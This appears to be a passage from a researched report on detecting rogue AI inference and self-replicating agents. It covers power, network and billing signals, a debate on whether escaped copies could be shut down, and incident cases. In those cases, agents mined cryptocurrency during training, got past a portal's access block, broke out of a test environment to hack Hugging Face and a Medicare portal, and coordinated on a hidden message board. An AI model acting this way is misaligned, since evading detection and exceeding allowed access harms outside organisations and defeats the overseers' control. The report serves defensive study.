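The owner of a home computer is in the best position to notice rogue inference. The fans run, the room warms up, and games may fail to load because the model has filled the graphics memory. At the electricity price assumed earlier, running the model around the clock would add about $32 to a monthly bill. A careful owner could confirm the cause in a minute by checking which program is using the GPU. Inference is harder to notice in an office, where the server may sit in a locked room and the person who pays for the electricity may never see it.

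Electricity companies have meter readings but usually no list of what a customer has plugged in. An extra 300 watts could come from a dehumidifier or an old freezer. An inference server drawing 11 kilowatts would use about as much power as a fast home charger for an electric car, but it would run all day, while a car charges for a few hours. A company could spot that constant load by comparing hourly readings, but it would have little reason to check while the customer paid, and it couldn't tell a language model from a cryptocurrency miner.

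Internet providers could see the weights being downloaded. A 12-billion-parameter model at 4 bits takes up 6 GB, about as much as an hour of very high-quality video, and a 35 GB file is no larger than many games. After that, the provider would see little of the inference unless the model was split across several homes. A household that uploads 57 GB every day stands out, although online backups and security cameras can upload a lot too.

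The internet provider is better placed than a machine's owner to notice a bot, while the reverse is true of inference. The owner's better view of inference helps if they are a victim, but not if they are running the rogue model on purpose.

### Could rogue systems be shut down completely?

People who worry about AI systems copying themselves disagree about how much this scattered hardware matters. Segerie (2024), in *We might be dropping the ball on Autonomous Replication and Adaptation*, argues that once a model can earn enough to pay for its own computing, copy itself and adapt to avoid detection, it will probably be too late to stop it. The weights would already be on file-sharing networks. Even shutting down every cloud provider wouldn't be enough, because people could restart the model at home and copies could lie dormant on local machines. Governments couldn't simply switch off the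 internet either, because cities depend on it for supplies. Segerie estimates a 60% chance that such a system would lead to a gradual loss of control.

The AI researcher Richard Ngo disagreed in the discussion that followed. He argued that a rogue system would operate on the fringes of society, constantly fighting efforts to find it, and would have to keep up with the leading AI companies on far less computing power. The more work its copies did, the easier they would be to detect. If it spent millions of dollars on computing power, it would in effect be a large criminal organisation, which the police would have many ways to pursue. Ngo thought it would be hard to stop such a system from making money through crime but relatively easy to stop it from paying for computing power. He also argued that a world able to pause AI development could easily restrict rogue systems.

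Hjalmar Wijk, another researcher in the discussion, agreed that people could limit the scale of rogue systems, and he did not claim that these systems could obtain even 5% of the world's GPUs, which would now be about 750,000 H100-equivalents. But he thought a concerted worldwide effort might still fail to shut down every system of roughly human ability. GPUs that nobody tracks are spread around the world, and some countries might adopt looser rules than others. He compared rogue systems to insurgent groups and hacker networks, which have often survived even when governments spent heavily on eliminating them.

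Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research was also less confident than Ngo. He thought it might be considerably harder to cut off rogue systems completely than to slow down AI development. He guessed that a serious attempt at such a slowdown could be 20% less likely to work if powerful AI systems were in the wild.

Ngo and Wijk are partly answering different questions, as a simple calculation shows. Suppose that each running copy makes *r* new copies a week on average, and that defenders then remove a share *p* of all copies. The number of copies changes each week by a factor of:

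(1 + *r*)(1 − *p*)

If *r* is 0.5, the number of copies falls only if defenders remove more than a third of them each week. If they remove half, 10,000 copies shrink to about 100 after 16 weeks and about one after 32 weeks. These numbers are invented, and they hold only if defenders are equally likely to find every copy. If 50 copies are on machines that nobody checks, they will survive however well the search goes elsewhere, and they can spread again when it stops. Complete shutdown therefore depends on the places where detection is least likely, while the size of the population, which is Ngo's main concern, depends on the average chance of detection.

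The size of the model matters to both arguments. Greenblatt suggested that a future model might need 5 TB even at 4 bits, which would fill eight to twelve servers with eight H100s each. Wijk considered a model of that size, with 10 trillion parameters at 8 bits, running on 20 such servers with links of 1 GB a second. He roughly estimated that they could produce about 15,000 tokens a second in total while using 20% to 25% of their computing capacity, which he considered borderline but probably workable. A 20 Mbit/s home connection has 1/400 of that bandwidth and would reduce even his theoretical maximum of 30,000 tokens a second to below 80.

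Ngo's case is strongest for the largest models, which need groups of servers with fast links, a lot of electricity and someone to maintain them, while Wijk's is strongest for models that fit on a gaming graphics card. Since that discussion in 2024, smaller models have become capable enough to run Guan and colleagues' experimental worm.

Segerie's dormant copies are harder to detect because a stored model is only a file. It draws no extra power, uses no GPU memory and sends no traffic, so it leaves none of the traces of inference. A search for the file could find public weights on many computers whose owners downloaded them legitimately.

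## What gave away the known cases

A dormant copy on somebody's disk gives defenders almost nothing to notice, but the AI agents caught so far were all active and left traces. Four cases reported between late 2025 and October 2026 are detailed enough to tell which trace somebody noticed first. In three of them, a company's own agent did something during training or testing that nobody had asked for. In the fourth, criminals built an agent to run on strangers' models.

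The companies had started their models themselves, on hardware they were entitled to use, so the inference was authorised even though the agents' actions were not. Only the criminals tried to use unauthorised inference, and the model they reached was a decoy.

### A firewall alert at Alibaba

*Let It Flow* (2025) describes ROME, an agent that a team linked to the Chinese company Alibaba trained by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks many times and is rewarded for success. Alibaba Cloud's managed firewall flagged a burst of security violations coming from the team's training servers. Some alerts were for attempts to reach internal network resources, and others were for traffic that looked like cryptocurrency mining.

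The team first suspected a configuration error or an outside intruder, but the violations kept returning at irregular times over several training runs. The team then compared the firewall's timestamps with system telemetry and training records, and found that the suspicious traffic always coincided with episodes in which the agent was using tools and running code. The agent had opened a remote-access connection to an outside address and diverted GPU capacity from training to mining, though its tasks required neither.

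GPU readings and costs do not seem to have raised the alarm. *Let It Flow* says the first signal came "not from training curves but from production-grade security telemetry". Training curves show how well a model is learning, so this alone doesn't rule out GPU readings. But the paper mentions no alert about GPU use, temperature or power, and it lists higher operating costs as a harm of the mining, not as a clue. The "system telemetry" may have included GPU readings, but the team used it only after the firewall alert, to find the source.

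The paper doesn't report when this happened, how many GPUs the agent diverted or how long it had been mining. A bill or a chart of GPU use might eventually have exposed the mining.

If the agent had used the same GPUs to run a second language model instead of a miner, that activity might not have set off an alert, because inference traffic is less distinctive than mining traffic. The agent's attempts to reach internal resources would still have set off alerts.

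### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was using a set of exercises called ExploitGym to test how well its models could attack computer systems. The models ran as agents in OpenAI's research environment, which was supposed to be isolated from the internet. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and some came from GPT-5.6 Sol.

The agents reached the internet and looked for answers to the exercises on Hugging Face, a site where people share models and datasets. According to OpenAI's August 2026 technical report, between 11 and 13 July the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's dataset-processing workers, gained administrator-level access to one of its clusters and downloaded four private code repositories.

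Hugging Face noticed the break-in first. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), its monitoring system uses a language model to sort security alerts, and a combination of alerts exposed the break-in. BotHunter combined weak signs in much the same way. Hugging Face published the disclosure on Thursday 16 July and wrote that it had detected the intrusion "earlier this week".

The agents first ran a command on Hugging Face's machines at 16:07 UTC on Saturday 11 July. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the company's later reconstruction, which covers about 17,600 actions and ends at 14:14 UTC on Monday 13 July. By then the security team had cut off network access, according to *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (noze, 2026). These times suggest a delay of about two days. The company has since changed its alerts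 so that serious ones reach a member of staff within minutes on any day of the week, so the weekend may have slowed its response.

The attack also left a trace typical of botnets. The agents installed a small program on the compromised workers to fetch new commands every five seconds, as often as the bots in the dental clinic did. Hugging Face hasn't said whether these check-ins contributed to the alarm.

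Hugging Face could tell from the attacker's behaviour that an autonomous agent was at work, but it couldn't see the computation behind it. When it published its disclosure, it didn't know which model the attacker was using, or whether it was commercial or had public weights. The GPUs were in OpenAI's data centres, so only OpenAI could connect them to the attack.

### Four warnings inside OpenAI

OpenAI had several chances to notice its agents' behaviour before it made that connection. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the technical report shows that the company missed some signs and failed to act on others. The table lists the main signs.

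| Date in 2026 | What somebody noticed | What OpenAI did |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 26 May | A team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | Its report describes no immediate action |
| 27 June | A security tool detected scanning inside the research network | Responders traced it to ExploitGym, but on-call staff advised that they didn't need to stop the test |
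| 4–5 July | Agents overloaded a server that supplied software packages, and it failed | Responders found an unauthorised administrator account, replaced the server and tightened access. Tests resumed on 7 July |
| 19 July | A security tool detected unusual requests linked to internal accounts | Responders began stopping the tests about five and a half hours later |

The first sighting came 46 days before the agents ran code at Hugging Face. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for detecting incidents still didn't understand the message board's significance by early July. The company therefore had usable signals in time but didn't act on them strongly enough, so the fifth premise failed rather than the third or fourth.

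Most of this account comes from OpenAI. It asked METR and Redwood Research for an independent analysis but limited them to events between 7 and 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). All four warnings fell outside that period.

The alert on 19 July came from an attack by agents on OpenAI's systems, which played no part in the earlier break-in. It had no direct connection to Hugging Face. Two days before, OpenAI had contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether the break-in had affected its data.

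On 20 July, responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had left on an outside service and asked Hugging Face to replace them. Hugging Face had already replaced two while responding to its own intrusion. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, describes this as the moment OpenAI found out it was responsible. Hugging Face had also found the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation. OpenAI identified its agents as the likely attackers nine days after they first ran code at Hugging Face.

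OpenAI mentions no GPU readings, power readings or bills among the signals. The overloaded package server comes closest to a sign of heavy resource use, but the agents overloaded it with requests. An ordinary program could have done the same, so the load didn't show that inference was running.

Unusually heavy inference would have been hard to spot because OpenAI gave some agents far more reasoning tokens than its products allow, to measure what the models could do at their best. Agents with larger allowances were more likely to join the message board, so token use and misbehaviour rose together. However, an agent working honestly on a difficult exercise would also have used a lot of tokens. Of the exercises that agents discussed on the board, 93% were among the 198 (out of 898) that no model has ever solved.

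OpenAI also had trouble finding all the running copies of its own models. By 23 July, staff reported that they had shut down every workload using that family of research models. Six days later, on 29 July, they found another, which had been receiving little traffic. The owner of the cluster had missed it even though it was authorised and so nobody had hidden it.

Since then, OpenAI has expanded a system that uses models to read an agent's written reasoning and check its actions. The company estimates, in hindsight, that this system would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face, but it gives no false-alarm rate. The system also needs access to the agent's reasoning, which a cloud provider renting out GPUs wouldn't normally have.

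A high false-alarm rate would be disruptive, because OpenAI now expects staff to pause the flagged activity if they can't show within 30 minutes that an alert is false. Its other planned defences cover network traffic, accounts and unusual behaviour on individual machines. The plan doesn't mention GPU telemetry, power or cost, although "workload anomalies" might include them.

### The Medicare portal

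An OpenAI agent got into an Australian government website three weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, and nobody noticed at the time. According to TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* (2026), the agent was researching public spending on medicine as part of an internal test. On 18 June, a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, blocked its access to some of the information it was looking for. The agent got past the restriction, opened public and non-public files, and wrote files to an internal server.

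OpenAI said it found no evidence that the agent had opened patient records. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said an investigation would examine why government systems failed to detect the breach, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

OpenAI discovered its agent's access to a Medicare portal on 11 August, after 54 days. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), the company was reviewing earlier training and testing because of the Hugging Face attack. Without that attack, it might not have looked. The first signal was an old record that OpenAI happened to have kept.

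OpenAI took another 30 days to tell the Australian government, in an email to a public inbox. Bot Mutiny, citing the Guardian, reports that government staff read the email the next day, informed Australia's cyber intelligence agency four days after that, and first asked OpenAI for details on 22 September, 96 days after the break-in.

The agent's computing needs could hardly have helped the portal's operators detect it. The operators could see requests arriving at a website, and these would have looked much the same whether a person, a simple script or a large model had sent them.

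### The agent that wrote to a decoy

In summer 2026, the security company Symantec was running a honeypot that looked like an unprotected AI service. Help Net Security's *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense* reports that an attack program sent it a complete set of instructions, apparently meant for a working model to carry out. The model was to find new targets, break into them, steal data and install cryptocurrency miners, for up to 100,000 steps without human approval. The request also described about 74 tools, some for controlling a botnet.

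People built this agent and chose its goals, so it wasn't an AI system acting for itself. It was an attempt at LLMjacking, but the stolen model would have directed an attack instead of answering a customer's questions. The operators would have avoided paying for inference and reduced their risk of being banned by a model company.

The first signal was the prompt, which Symantec received because the operators mistook its honeypot for a real service. Nobody has reported how long the agent had been in use before then. A day after the first prompt, a related request arrived from a different address with a script for installing mining software. The honeypot didn't execute the agent's tools (Infosecurity Magazine, 2026), so the case provides no evidence of how the agent would have affected a victim's GPU or bill.

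Symantec's honeypot logged more than 127,000 requests from tens of thousands of addresses. Most of the requests came from people or programs looking for model servers, trying stolen keys or searching for exposed configuration files. Researchers had to pick the agent's instructions out of this traffic.

The owner of a real server would have had different clues, either token charges on a commercial account or lost processing time on a self-hosted model. An owner who logged prompts could also have read the attack plan in plain language, though someone who leaves a model server open to the internet may not check its logs.

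Zenity Labs' *Bring Your Own Agent* describes a similar discovery. On 19 March 2026, somebody connected an agent based on Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, to one of the company's decoys. The requests had Codex's label, but anyone can fake that, so the researchers sent requests from a real copy of Codex and found that the structure matched. This method can identify the software behind an agent, but it can't show whether the user has permission. Zenity could treat the visitor as an intruder only because nobody had permission to use the decoy.

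### How often compute, power or billing came first

The table gives the Hugging Face attack two rows, because the victim and the developer noticed different things.

| Case | Where the model ran | What it did | First signal | Who noticed | How long it took |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ROME | Training servers on Alibaba Cloud | Mined cryptocurrency and opened an outside connection | Network traffic | Alibaba Cloud's firewall, then the ROME team | Unknown |
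| Hugging Face attack, seen by the victim | OpenAI's research environment | Broke into servers and copied private data | A combination of security alerts | Hugging Face | About 2 days |
| Hugging Face attack, seen by the developer | OpenAI's research environment | Also attacked OpenAI's own systems | A staff sighting in May; the alert that led to action was about internal accounts | OpenAI | 9 days from the break-in to the link with its agents |
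| Medicare portal | OpenAI's systems | Opened non-public files | A review of old records | OpenAI | 54 days |
| Symantec's honeypot | Nowhere, because the target was a decoy | Asked a model to plan and run attacks | The agent's own prompt | Symantec | On arrival, but the agent's age is unknown |

None of the four cases was first detected through compute, power or billing. Most of the first signals, such as mining traffic, scanning, odd account behaviour and contact with a decoy, would be familiar to anyone who looks for botnets. These signals exposed what the agents did to other computers, so they would have worked equally well against ordinary malware.

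Four cases are too few to estimate a rate. If one of these resource signals came first in half of all cases, a random sample of four would include no such case about 6% of the time. If it came first in a quarter of cases, that would happen about 32% of the time. The effective sample is also smaller than four, because two of the cases involve the same company, which found one only because of the other.

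Billing works better for detecting some thefts by people, such as those of the Gemini keys, because the thief runs up charges on an account that somebody else pays for. None of the three company cases fits that description. The agent Symantec caught might have run up such charges if it had found a real commercial account instead of a decoy.

Even among human misuse, bills played no reported part in exposing the AWS mining campaign, GTG-1002 or the ShadowRay miners.

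### The cases nobody noticed

A list of known cases leaves out the ones nobody noticed, which may have been quieter. As an invented example, suppose there are 100 cases. In 20 of them the agent attacks other computers, and defenders notice half of these. In the other 80 the agent runs without attacking anything, and defenders notice 5%. The known cases would then be ten attacks and four quiet ones, so attacks would make up 71% of known cases but only 20% of all cases. Anyone studying only the known cases would overestimate how useful network alarms are.

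Some cases came to light only when a company searched its records. Securonix's *Episode II* reports that Anthropic found incidents of its own by reviewing more than 141,000 past sessions after OpenAI's disclosure, and that two of the affected organisations learned of them only from Anthropic. Securonix sells security monitoring and was relaying other reports. But together with the Medicare case, this suggests that victims often miss such intrusions, and that developers who haven't searched their records may find more.

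Such reviews can happen only if someone has stored the agent's activity and wants to read it. AI companies record their tests in detail, so their cases are more likely to become known than those involving a stolen model on a private server. Security companies also have a commercial reason to publicise what their decoys catch.

Compute signals, such as power readings, may also be absent from the known cases partly because defenders weren't checking them. Security teams have used firewalls and account alerts for decades, but GPU telemetry is still a new way to look for misuse.

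We can learn especially little about compute signals from the two OpenAI cases. The GPUs were running models OpenAI had chosen, for tests it had planned and was paying for, so there was no particular reason for their power draw or cost to look abnormal, even while the agents were breaking into other organisations. We would expect no compute alarm in these cases even if such alarms work well against a stolen model on a hijacked server. We can learn even less from Symantec's case, since no model ran.

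ROME is the best test of the four cases because some of its GPU capacity was doing unauthorised work. A monitor like Rahman and Tajdari's might have detected the switch from training to mining, but the ROME team doesn't mention having one. A firewall raised the alarm first, but that doesn't show that GPU telemetry would have failed.

None of the four accounts reports an agent copying its weights to another machine. The transfer of a model, which is the largest network trace that rogue inference can leave, therefore could not have given any of these agents away.
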